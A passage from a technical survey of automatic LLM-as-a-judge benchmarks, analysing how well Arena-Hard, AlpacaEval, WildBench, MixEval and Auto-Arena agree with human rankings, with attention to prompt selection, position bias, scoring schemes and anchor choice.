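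Most of these correlations have wide margins of error. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.83 to 0.97 for Arena-Hard's rho of 0.932 and about 0.80 to 0.97 for length-controlled AlpacaEval's 0.919. Arena-Hard's lead amounts to two of the 190 pairs of models. Even the improvement from 0.94 to 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues reported for length control had a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

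Published intervals can also leave out part of the uncertainty. Lushtaku and colleagues resampled the models, which shows how much rho might change with a different selection. Their best judge had a rho of 0.78, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.92. Han and Kim resampled battles between the same nine models, and their interval for the median tau was much narrower, from 0.56 to 0.72. It leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of models.

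Noise does not fully explain the low figures from 2026. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked models by comparing them with a single anchor, the rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with the ranking the same judge produced by comparing every pair of models. The benchmark therefore measured the judge's preferences fairly precisely, but the tau of 0.48 shows that those preferences, on those prompts, differed from those of Arena's voters. Han and Kim's judges read the same prompts and answers as the voters, so a difference in prompts cannot explain their results.

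### Models of similar strength

A developer comparing two versions of one model needs the benchmark to order models that are close together, and a correlation over a wide range reveals little about that. To measure it directly, Gao and colleagues restricted Kendall's tau to pairs whose Arena ratings differ by no more than a threshold u:

τᵤ = (Cᵤ − Dᵤ) / √((Cᵤ + Dᵤ + T₁ᵤ)(Cᵤ + Dᵤ + T₂ᵤ)).

The symbols are defined as before, but they cover only the pairs within the threshold. The researchers also excluded pairs whose confidence intervals on Arena overlap. Otherwise, a benchmark would score lower for failing to order models that thousands of voters could not order either.

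They applied the measure to 18 models, with Arena's ratings of 30 July 2024 as the reference. As they lowered u, agreement fell sharply for almost every combination of judge, prompts and scoring method. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by about 0.25 when the ratings were only about 40 points apart, which means one more pair in every eight was in the wrong order.

A 40-point lead means people prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time. That lead is small, but it is larger than most gaps between today's leading models. Arena's top 50 models span 55 points, and if they were evenly spread, more than 90% of pairs would be less than 40 points apart.

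Perlitz and colleagues found the same pattern across many kinds of benchmark, including multiple-choice exams. Benchmarks agreed less on the order of models with neighbouring ranks than on the order of random sets of the same size, and the difference grew as the sets became smaller. Benchmarks almost never agreed on the order of the top three models. The decline therefore isn't limited to language-model judges, because nearly equal things are hard to order with any measurement that has some error.

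### Individual verdicts and whole rankings

Rankings contain few data points, so it is tempting to check a judge on individual pairs of answers, where each human vote supplies one. The usual measure of instance-level agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected if the judge and the person chose independently at their usual rates. If both pick the left-hand answer half the time, pₑ is 0.5, and matching on 60% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.2.

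Judges' kappas against Arena votes are low. Han and Kim's five judges scored from 0.05 to 0.30. Lushtaku and colleagues' tuned judges scored from 0.11 to 0.17, but the researchers themselves reached only 0.2 when they labelled 200 battles, so much of the shortfall comes from differences in taste between people. Han and Kim's method also lowers kappa. They removed battles that voters had called ties but let the judges declare ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Their best judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched the voter on roughly 70% of the battles in which it chose a winner, assuming that wins split evenly between left and right.

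The same judge ranked the nine models with a tau of 0.89, which means only two of 36 pairs were in the wrong order. A judge can be mediocre on single verdicts and still rank models well because a ranking averages over many verdicts. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and a judge agrees with them 70% of the time, whichever model they prefer. The judge then picks A on 54% of prompts (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). This lead is smaller than the one people gave A, but with enough prompts the judge will reliably rank A above B.

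Now suppose a judge matches people 80% of the time but makes all its errors in B's favour. It agrees with them on every prompt where they prefer B and on two-thirds of those where they prefer A, so it picks A on only 40% of prompts and ranks B first. Although this judge is more accurate on individual pairs, it puts the models in the wrong order, and adding prompts would only make that order look more certain.

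Gera and colleagues measured this kind of bias as the average difference between a model's win rates with the judge and with Arena's voters, across all its opponents. They first adjusted for some judges' tendency to exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models. Most judges favoured Athene-70B, often by enough to rank it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose bias varied more from model to model tended to produce worse rankings; the correlation between this variation and ranking quality was −0.56.

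Judges that exaggerated the gaps between models tended to rank the models better, with a correlation of 0.55. For example, when people preferred one model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B as a judge often preferred it more than 90% of the time. Exaggeration makes a judge less accurate at predicting win rates, but it means fewer prompts are needed to show which of two models ranks higher.

Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, which tests judges on individual pairs of answers, and found that the better judges there were not always better at ranking models. However, the two tests used different prompts, and some developers may have tuned their judges to do well on RewardBench. Gao and colleagues used the same prompts, answers and human labels to rank 12 judges in two ways, by accuracy on individual pairs and by how well each judge's ranking of 22 models matched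 the human one. The two rankings of judges differed substantially. The ranking based on model order closely resembled the one they obtained from Arena, which used other models and prompts.

Han and Kim's results suggest otherwise. In their study, ranking the judges by kappa gave the same order as ranking them by tau, apart from ties in tau. This is weak evidence against the earlier findings, because there were only five judges and one of them, GPT-6 Luna, was so far behind (kappa 0.05, tau 0.17) that any measure would show the gap. When judges have similar kappas, bias towards particular models can easily determine which judge produces the best ranking.

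A few hundred votes give a fairly precise kappa, so checking individual pairs is useful for rejecting poor judges. Choosing among the remaining judges requires a comparison of rankings. As a practical compromise, Han and Kim take only the pairs of models that human votes clearly separate and count how often the judge reaches the same conclusion. Flash-Lite did so on 22 of 23 pairs. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 and agreed with the human votes on seven of those, no better than chance.

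### Recommendations for testing agreement

Perlitz and colleagues' study, which also appeared under the title *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, turns its findings into four recommendations:

- Use at least ten models, and preferably more, chosen at random from the full range available.
- Report agreement at several levels of detail, for example for groups of 5, 10 and 20 models with neighbouring ranks.
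- Combine several suitable benchmarks into one reference by averaging each model's win rates.
- Judge a correlation by comparing it with those of other benchmarks against the same reference, instead of using a fixed threshold such as 0.8.

Together, choosing models this way, using a combined reference and standardising the measure cut the standard deviation of the agreement results from 0.31 to 0.10. The choice of models contributed most, reducing the standard deviation to 0.20.

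The advice on models applies directly to benchmarks of human preference, with one qualification. A random sample of models from the full range gives a stable figure, but it also tends to give a high one. A developer comparing similar models should therefore give more weight to the result for neighbouring ranks, even though it is less stable.

Combining references is harder to apply. Perlitz and colleagues' examples include general-purpose benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and an average over these would reflect knowledge and reasoning as well as what people like. To predict human preference, developers should combine only human rankings, such as votes from several sites, but few of these exist. Agreement between automatic benchmarks is a poor substitute. In Perlitz and colleagues' data, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench had taus of 0.82 and 0.87 with Arena, but only 0.57 with each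 other.

Fixed thresholds are hard to justify because the same agreement produces different numbers on different measures. Across the benchmarks in the study, Pearson's correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks, was about 0.2 higher than tau for typical values, yet researchers have applied a cutoff of 0.8 to both. The proposed replacement counts a benchmark as agreeing with the reference if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. This test is lenient because, if the correlations follow a bell curve, about five benchmarks in six will pass, however poor the average is. It can identify an unusually bad benchmark, but a developer deciding whether to rely on one still needs to know how many pairs of similar models it puts in the wrong order.

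## Choosing the prompts

Benchmark developers can choose prompts that resemble what people ordinarily ask, or prompts that reveal differences between strong models. These aims conflict because many ordinary requests are so easy that every good model answers them well. In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts of two benchmarks by task and found that more than half of AlpacaEval's prompts ask for information and only 6% involve coding, whereas 57% of Arena-Hard's involve coding or debugging.

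### Ordinary prompts and difficult prompts

AlpacaEval includes the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Any recent chat model will get it right, so a judge comparing two answers has to choose by wording or length, or more or less at random. Suppose the better of two models wins 70% of the prompts that show a difference and half of the rest. Its overall win rate is 54% if one prompt in five shows a difference and 66% if four in five do. The second lead over 50% is four times as large, so about a sixteenth as many prompts would establish it with the same confidence.

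Difficult prompts seem to separate stronger models from weaker ones better. Li and colleagues rated the quality of Arena prompts on a seven-point scale, sampled 50 at each rating, and had a judge compare the answers of three pairs of models. The stronger model in each pair won more clearly as the rating rose.

The argument for ordinary prompts is that users care about the tasks they actually have, and a model that is best at debugging may not be best at writing emails. The mixture of tasks can determine which of two models scores higher. On AlpacaEval, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra preference training had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, compared with 34.4% for the much larger Llama 3 70B. On WildBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, the larger model scored 60.4 and the smaller one 53.9, although the two were about level on creative tasks and requests for information. Lin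 and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and the rest to its instructions to the judge.

### How BenchBuilder selects prompts

Arena-Hard's prompts come from BenchBuilder, a procedure that Li and colleagues designed to find difficult prompts in a large collection without human labour. They applied it to 200,000 prompts from Arena, in five steps:

1. Remove duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and prompts in languages other than English.
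2. Convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group prompts with similar embeddings. This produced about 4,000 topics.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt against seven criteria and give one point for each that it meets. The criteria are specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
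4. Discard prompts with fewer than six points, and whole topics whose average is below five.
5. Choose 250 of the remaining topics at random (there were more than 500) and take two prompts from each.

"Yo, what up my brother" meets none of the criteria. "Who was the president of the US in 1975" meets four, because it is specific and has a factual answer. A physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane meets all except creativity, and a request for a program that counts the faces in a video meets all seven. Most prompts fall short of the threshold. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rated 75,000 Arena prompts, 17.9% met at least six criteria and only 0.2% met all seven.

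Grouping by topic prevents a few popular requests from filling the benchmark. But a rare topic then contributes as many prompts as a common one, so the final 500 don't reflect how often people ask about each topic.

To check the ratings, the researchers compared GPT-4 Turbo's labels for 200 prompts with the majority vote of three other models, and the two matched 85.6% of the time. This shows the criteria are clear enough for different models to apply in much the same way, but no people took part in the check.

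Li and colleagues estimated that rating 200,000 prompts would cost about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo, or about $45 with the open-weight model Llama 3 70B. They assumed 250 tokens per prompt at $10 or $0.90 per million tokens. The actual cost was probably higher, because the instructions describing the seven criteria are longer than 250 tokens and ask the model to explain each verdict. Even so, the procedure is far cheaper than hiring experts. The 500 multiple-choice questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, cost more than $120,000 to produce.

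### Selected prompts against random ones

The best test of the procedure is to compare the prompts it selects with a random sample from the same source. Li and colleagues ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and took 250 from the highest-rated topics. Ranking models on these prompts gave a Spearman's rho of 0.915 with the human ranking, compared with 0.455 for 250 random WildChat prompts.

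The gap is striking, but the published percentages are consistent with a test of only ten models. For a test of that size, the usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.25 to 0.84 for the random prompts and 0.67 to 0.98 for the selected prompts. A second experiment, with 20 models and 500 prompts per set, is more reliable. The selected Arena prompts had a rho of 0.947, compared with 0.647 and 0.725 for two random samples.

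Random prompts did worse even though Arena's voters mostly judge ordinary requests. Noise explains only part of the difference. The random samples still separated about 75% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 80.5% for the selected prompts, but they put many more pairs in the wrong order. A likely explanation is that when both answers are adequate, the judge's preferences decide the verdict, and these differ from the voters'. If so, adding more random prompts wouldn't help.

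Llama 3 70B, the cheaper annotator, selected prompts about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. In another test with ten models, the prompts selected by each had a rho of 0.964, while two random samples had 0.733 and 0.709. A developer repeating the procedure therefore has little reason to pay for the more expensive model.

### The same judges on two prompt sets

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval differ in more than their prompts, so Gao and colleagues tested both prompt sets with the same 12 judges, 18 models and comparison method. In plain pairwise comparison, rankings from Arena-Hard's prompts correlated more closely (higher rho) with Arena's ranking for every judge. The table shows the results for seven of the judges.

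| Judge | Rho with AlpacaEval's prompts | Rho with Arena-Hard's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.13 | 0.28 |

Using Arena-Hard's prompts instead of AlpacaEval's improved the strongest judges only slightly. GPT-4 Turbo put 17 of 153 model pairs in the wrong order with AlpacaEval's prompts and 12 with Arena-Hard's. Weaker judges usually improved much more, but none became good enough to rely on. Arena-Hard's prompt set is also smaller, so it costs less to run with the same method.

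Gao and colleagues write that Arena-Hard's prompts always gave higher correlations, but their own results include exceptions, mostly when judges scored one answer at a time. With Llama 3.1 70B, for example, rho fell from 0.88 to 0.72 when the researchers converted such scores into wins and losses. Their experiment also can't show whether difficulty caused the gains, because Arena-Hard's prompts come from the site that supplied the human ranking and AlpacaEval's do not. The comparison with random Arena prompts is better evidence about difficulty because all its prompts had the same source.

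### Real user tasks: WildBench

WildBench keeps difficult prompts without letting one kind of task dominate. Lin and colleagues started with a million WildChat conversations, removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no single user had much influence. Three models then rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers discarded those all three considered easy. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks in roughly the proportions of the original collection. Human reviewers then removed the nonsensical ones, which left 1,024.

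WildBench has two modes. In the cheaper one, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 using a checklist written for that task. Evaluating a model this way takes ten minutes and costs $5, a quarter of Arena-Hard's price. The other mode compares each answer with those of three baseline models and costs three to four times as much.

The researchers report that the cheap mode agrees with people better than Arena-Hard does, with a Pearson correlation of 0.95 against 0.91, but those figures cover only six top models. On all 14 models in the comparison, rho was 0.943 for the cheap mode, 0.965 for Arena-Hard and 0.978 for the mode with three baselines. With so few models, these differences are too small to establish an order. The results suggest that developers can use a much broader mixture of tasks than Arena-Hard's without losing much agreement, even when the reference is Arena's ranking for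 hard prompts.

### Questions with known answers: MixEval

Another way to save money is to avoid judging open-ended answers. For *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find questions people had asked on the web, and collected about two million. They matched each sampled web question with the most similar one from 18 existing tests that have answer keys, such as MMLU and TriviaQA. The resulting benchmark has 4,000 questions, and a harder version has 1,000.

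When the researchers drew questions from the same tests without matching them individually to web questions, the resulting benchmarks agreed with people considerably less. MixEval had a rho of 0.93 with Arena's ranking and the harder version had 0.96, at 6% of the time and cost of running MMLU. Part of the saving comes from short answers, which the researchers estimate at 20 tokens, compared with 329 for an open-ended prompt. The method still uses a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to compare answers with the key, which is much easier than deciding which of two essays people would prefer.

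The high correlations come from models whose Arena ratings span about 360 points, so they show little about models of similar strength. Scoring against an answer key also doesn't measure tone, layout or helpfulness. Ni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the scores of base models and those of their chat versions. They conclude that abilities gained in the first stage of training may matter more to people than later refinements. The same result suggests that MixEval may barely distinguish two refinements of one base model.

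### Questions written by models: Auto-Arena

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces human prompts entirely with new questions that a language model writes in eight categories, including writing, coding and role play. Two models answer each question, criticise each other's answers and pose follow-up questions over three rounds. Five other models then judge the whole exchange, read one another's verdicts and vote.

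The method's rho with Arena's English ranking was 0.917 on nine models and 0.921 on a larger set of 15. Without the debates, rho on the nine models was 0.867, but with so few models that drop amounts to three extra swaps of neighbours in the ranking. In the same study, Arena-Hard's rho fell from 0.857 on nine models to 0.454 on 15. The latter is far below what other studies found, so it is a doubtful basis for comparison.

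Auto-Arena saves the work of collecting and renewing prompts, but doesn't necessarily make judging cheaper. A new model on a leaderboard of ten meets four opponents on 40 questions each. Five judges give verdicts before and after their discussion, making 1,600 judgements of long transcripts, compared with Arena-Hard's 1,000 judgements of single exchanges. The mix of questions also reflects the designers' choice of categories, with equal numbers in each, rather than what users ask.

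### Drift towards technical tasks

BenchBuilder's criteria favour technical prompts, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A request for comfort after a bad day could hardly earn points for technical accuracy or domain knowledge. BenchBuilder also draws its prompts from Arena, whose visitors ask more technical questions than the public does. Ni and colleagues found this by comparing Arena conversations with questions from the web and with conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

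Developers can detect the drift by sorting the benchmark's prompts into categories and comparing the shares with those of their own users' requests. Another sign is that the benchmark agrees better with Arena's ranking for hard prompts than with its general ranking, as Arena-Hard did. The cheapest remedy is to weight each category's results by its share of real use, which requires no new judgements but works only if the benchmark has enough prompts in the neglected categories. Otherwise, developers have to sample by category from the start, as WildBench's developers did. Arena-Hard v2.0 added a separate group of creative-writing prompts.

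### Training on the published prompts

Once a benchmark's prompts are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or because the prompts appear in text collected from the web. Scores then rise without a matching improvement for users. Training on prompts that are only similar can also raise scores. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data roughly doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard.

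The clearest sign that a model has been trained on the published prompts is that it does much better on them than on a private set made in the same way. BenchBuilder can make such a set for almost nothing, since Arena-Hard used only 250 of more than 500 suitable topics. The only extra expense is about $20 to evaluate each model a second time. WildBench took a different precaution and had WildChat's maintainers leave the benchmark's tasks out of the public collection.

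Ni and colleagues can renew MixEval in under a minute by sampling different web questions and repeating the matching. Across five versions, a model's score had a standard deviation of only 0.36 points out of 100. They report that 85% of the questions in two versions combined were unique to one of them, so about a quarter of a new version's questions were also in the old one. The new questions still come from published tests, so redrawing offers little protection against a model that has trained on all of those tests. Auto-Arena's newly written questions avoid this weakness.

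### Saturation

Prompts stop being useful when all the leading models handle them equally well. On a test with right answers, their scores cluster near the top. By May 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o were within a point of one another on MixEval, at about 88%. In pairwise benchmarks, a stronger anchor can lower win rates that are close to 100%, but it won't help if most prompts no longer reveal a difference. Separability then falls, even between models that people can still tell apart.

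MixEval's harder version shows how developers can replace easy questions. Ni and colleagues gave each question i a difficulty score,

ξᵢ = Σⱼ μⱼaᵢⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if model j answered the question wrongly and 0 if it answered correctly, and μⱼ is the model's overall accuracy. A mistake by a model with 88% accuracy therefore adds more than a mistake by one with 50%. The procedure favours questions with high scores but rejects any that would move the mixture of topics too far from the original. On the harder version, the same three models scored between 62.6% and 64.7%, which left them room to improve. Updating it takes about two minutes if GPT-4 Turbo's answers alone determine the difficulty.

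Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so BenchBuilder and WildBench rely on language models to judge which prompts are difficult. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and tasks they rated as hard may be routine for current models.

Selecting a new set of prompts with BenchBuilder costs $45 to $500 by its developers' estimate. Scores on the new set aren't comparable with scores on the old one, so every model on the leaderboard has to answer the new prompts. Judging those answers costs another $400 for 20 models at Arena-Hard's price.

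### Other languages and long conversations

Arena-Hard and WildBench contain only English prompts, and MixEval is 95% English, so developers can't tell from the scores alone whether a model does as well in other languages. They have to compare the scores with human rankings for each language. If a model ranks much higher in one language than in another, the English result doesn't carry over.

Covering other languages is relatively cheap when a model writes the questions. Zhao and colleagues translated Auto-Arena's instructions into Chinese and ran a tournament of 11 models. For the seven that also appeared in Arena's Chinese ranking, rho between the two rankings was 0.929. Models advertised as proficient in Chinese, such as Qwen 1.5, scored higher than they had in English.

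Long conversations are harder to include. Arena-Hard has none, and MT-Bench stops at two turns. WildBench includes up to four earlier turns, which raises the average length of its prompts to about 3,400 characters, compared with 406 for Arena-Hard, making every answer and judgement more expensive. Those earlier turns are fixed and each model writes only the next reply, so WildBench can test whether a model uses what came before, but not whether its own earlier answers would have confused the user or led the conversation astray. In Auto-Arena, the conversation does develop with each reply, but each model is talking to a rival model that tries to expose its weaknesses, which few users do.

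## Choosing how responses are compared

A developer who chooses pairwise comparison over pointwise scoring must also decide which models to pair. Most benchmarks pair every model with a single anchor. The alternative is a round-robin, which compares every model with every other.

The table shows how many judgements each scheme takes for n models and m prompts. The pairwise figures apply when the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and the anchor is not one of the n models.

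| Scheme | Judgements | 10 models, 500 prompts | Adding an eleventh model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | mn | 5,000 | 500 |
| Comparison with an anchor | 2mn | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Round-robin | mn(n − 1) | 45,000 | 10,000 |

Pointwise scoring is the cheapest method, but Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that it might miss small differences between answers. They also warned that its scores would probably shift more than pairwise results if the judge changed.

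### Position bias

Pairwise judges have their own weakness, position bias, which means they sometimes choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Han and Kim showed their five judges every pair of answers in both orders. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict both times on 89.4% of pairs, and GPT-6 Luna on 78.5%. Small models can be much worse. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a test on 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs and Llama 3 8B on 76%, which is worse than choosing at random.

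The position that judges favour varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1 mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. The layout of the prompt also matters. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of news articles, and reversing the order of the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge and layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, whether that was the first or the second. A correction worked out for one layout could therefore worsen the bias in another.

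Showing the judge both orders removes the bias even if its direction is unknown. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on 20% of prompts, and prefers model A on 60% of the others. A wins 68% of prompts if its answer always comes first, but only 48% if it always comes second, and so looks weaker than the other model. If the judge sees both orders and contradictory verdicts count as a tie, worth half a win, A's win rate is 58%.

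Putting the answers in random order, as AlpacaEval does, also gives 58% on average and takes half as many judgements. It adds some noise, because the winner is now random whenever the judge chooses by position. In this example, the standard error with 500 prompts is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 when the judge sees both orders, which takes 1,000 judgements. But using 1,000 judgements on 1,000 prompts in random order would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points. Showing the judge both orders is therefore most useful when the developer can't easily get more prompts or answers.

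Letting the judge declare a tie often doesn't help with close calls. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option, inconsistency rose in six of the eight combinations, largely because judges chose "equal" in one order and a winner in the other. Also asking for a written analysis of each summary reduced inconsistency when judges rated qualities such as coherence separately, but they then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, which leaves few decisive results for ranking models. Forcing a choice in each order and recording contradictions as ties is simpler.

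A consistent judge doesn't necessarily agree with people. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent (83.0%) than Opus 5.5, but its ranking of models was closer to the human ranking, with a tau of 0.89 compared with 0.67 for Opus. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) offers a partial explanation: judges are inconsistent mostly on closely matched pairs, which often matter least for recovering the overall ranking. But these pairs matter a great deal to a developer whose models are all closely matched.

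### When pointwise scoring is enough

Gao and colleagues compared the schemes using the same 12 judges and 18 models as in their test of prompt sets. For pointwise scoring, the judge marked each answer from 0 to 9, and the score was the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if the judge assigned a probability of 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8, the score was 7.4. The anchor was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was also one of the 18 models.

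The table gives Spearman's rho with Arena's ranking for seven of the judges on Arena-Hard's prompts. Pointwise results are averages, and pairwise results use the Bradley–Terry model.

| Judge | Pointwise | Anchor, binary verdicts | Anchor, five levels | Round-robin, binary verdicts | Round-robin, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
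| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| *Judgements* | *9,000* | *17,000* | *17,000* | *153,000* | *153,000* |

Pointwise scoring was enough for the two strongest judges. With GPT-4o, it put 10 of 153 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 15 for the binary round-robin, which took 17 times as many judgements. The difference is too small to show that pointwise scoring is better, but the extra judgements did not appear to help here. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the round-robin did slightly better with both judges (0.91 against 0.85 for GPT-4 Turbo).

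Many weaker judges needed to compare answers in pairs to rank models well. Gao and colleagues found that when these judges scored answers one at a time (pointwise scoring), they gave most answers very similar marks, so the models' averages were almost useless for ranking. Seeing two answers together forces the judge to choose between them. However, GPT-4o mini did better with pointwise scoring on both prompt sets, and so did Qwen 2.5 72B when the alternative was pairwise comparison with plain binary verdicts. All 12 judges are now old, so a developer should test a current judge both ways before assuming that it is strong enough for pointwise scoring.

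A longer scale separates answers better, but not in proportion to its number of levels. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 candidate answers for use as training data. A scale from 0 to 100 gave as much detail as 7 to 12 equally used levels, about two to three times as much as a scale from 1 to 5. With pass or fail, answers tied for the top score on more than three-quarters of prompts. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Gao and colleagues did, breaks many ties without extra judgements, but it requires a judge whose token probabilities are available.

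Comparing the schemes using equal numbers of judgements is fairer to pointwise scoring. When Gao and colleagues cut the round-robin to match, pointwise scoring was slightly better with strong judges, while pairwise comparison remained better with some weaker ones. They also found that a fixed number of comparisons should cover as many prompts as possible, because comparing more pairs of models on fewer prompts lowered agreement with Arena.

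### Verdict scales and aggregation

A pairwise judge can also rate how much better one answer is. Arena-Hard's judge uses five levels: much better, slightly better, tied, slightly worse and much worse. When fitting a Bradley–Terry model, Arena-Hard's developers count a "much better" win as three "slightly better" wins, and Gao and colleagues did the same.

The extra detail in five-level verdicts usually made the ranking worse, lowering rho for 20 of the 24 combinations of judge and prompt set in the round-robins. With AlpacaEval's prompts, rho fell from 0.88 to 0.66 for GPT-4o and from 0.90 to 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B. With Arena-Hard's prompts, it rose clearly for Qwen 2.5 72B and very slightly for GPT-4 Turbo. Gao and colleagues suggest that weaker judges have trouble following the more complicated instructions.

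The extra weight for clear wins may be another cause. Suppose model A is slightly better on 60 of 100 prompts and model B is much better on the other 40. A wins 60% of binary comparisons, but if clear wins count triple, B has 120 points to A's 60. Arena's voters choose the better response without saying how much better it is, so a ranking that rewards large margins measures something slightly different from the human ranking.

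The method of aggregation matters most for pointwise scores. A developer can compare two models' scores on each prompt and count the higher one as a win, instead of averaging the scores. With Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval's prompts, this raised rho from 0.56 to 0.88 without any new judgements. The conversion helps when most differences are small but favour the same model. If A scores 0.02 higher than B on 90 prompts and a full point lower on 10, B has the higher average, but A wins 90% of the prompts. The conversion can also do harm, because it gives a negligible difference the same weight as a large one. With Qwen 2.5 72B on Arena-Hard's prompts, it lowered rho from 0.87 to 0.67.

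For binary round-robins, Gao and colleagues got the same ranking from win rates as from the Bradley–Terry model. This is mathematically guaranteed when every model meets every other equally often, because Bradley–Terry strengths are then in the same order as total wins.

### The choice of anchor

Developers often choose a very strong or well-known model as the anchor. Gao and colleagues found early evidence that this is a mistake. For most of their strong judges, agreement with Arena fell as the anchor's Arena rating rose. To study the question in more detail, Don-Yehiya and colleagues later took 22 models' answers to Arena-Hard v2.0's 750 prompts and had five open-weight judges compare every pair of models on every prompt. Each judge made 173,250 comparisons, for a total of 866,250.

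With a full set of comparisons, testing an anchor takes no further judging. The researchers kept only the comparisons with the anchor and ranked all the models by their results against it. They then compared this ranking with the judge's round-robin ranking and with Arena's.

Agreement was highest when the anchor was a mid-ranked model and lowest when it was one of the strongest or weakest. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst anchor for all five judges, whichever reference the researchers used. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using o3 as the anchor put 21 of 231 pairs in a different order from the round-robin, compared with only five for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

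An extreme anchor gives the same result against almost everyone. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so a count of wins on those prompts says nothing about which of the others is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure the problem as the share of informative comparisons:

I = [1 / (m · n(n − 1)/2)] Σᵢ Σₐ﹤ᵦ 1(vᵢₐ ≠ vᵢᵦ).

Here vᵢₐ is the judge's verdict on model a against the anchor for prompt i. The expression in the second sum is 1 if models a and b get different verdicts and 0 otherwise. The result is the average share of prompts on which the anchor distinguishes two models.

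With only wins and losses, this share can't be much more than half. If the anchor beats a fraction w of the models on a prompt, it separates about 2w(1 − w) of the pairs, which peaks at one half when w is one half. The judges in the study used five levels, which raised the limit. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the share ranged from 45% with o3 as the anchor to 61% with o3 Mini. Even the best anchor therefore failed to separate a typical pair of models on 39% of prompts. Any calculation of how many prompts a benchmark needs has to account for this loss.

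| Anchor (judge: DeepSeek-V3) | Informative comparisons | Tau with the judge's round-robin | Tau with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 45% | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 58% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59% | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| o3 Mini | 61% | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Across all 22 anchors, informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in agreement with the round-robin, but it predicted agreement with people less well. Qwen3 235B was among the worst anchors for reproducing DeepSeek-V3's own preferences but the second best for matching Arena's. Part of that difference is probably luck, because the correlation is based on so few models, so avoiding bad anchors is more realistic than finding the best one.

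A bad anchor can lower agreement with Arena as much as a bad judge can. Changing the anchor moved tau with Arena by about 0.2 to 0.3, depending on the judge. When the researchers compared every pair, tau differed by 0.18 between the best and worst of the five judges.

Comparing every pair of models (a round-robin) barely improved agreement with people over comparing each model with a single anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the round-robin had a tau of 0.495 with Arena, while single anchors averaged 0.480. The gap was smaller for the other four judges, and for one of them the average anchor was slightly ahead. This result depends on having enough prompts, because the average anchor matched the round-robin only at around 600 prompts, and o3 as an anchor never matched it.

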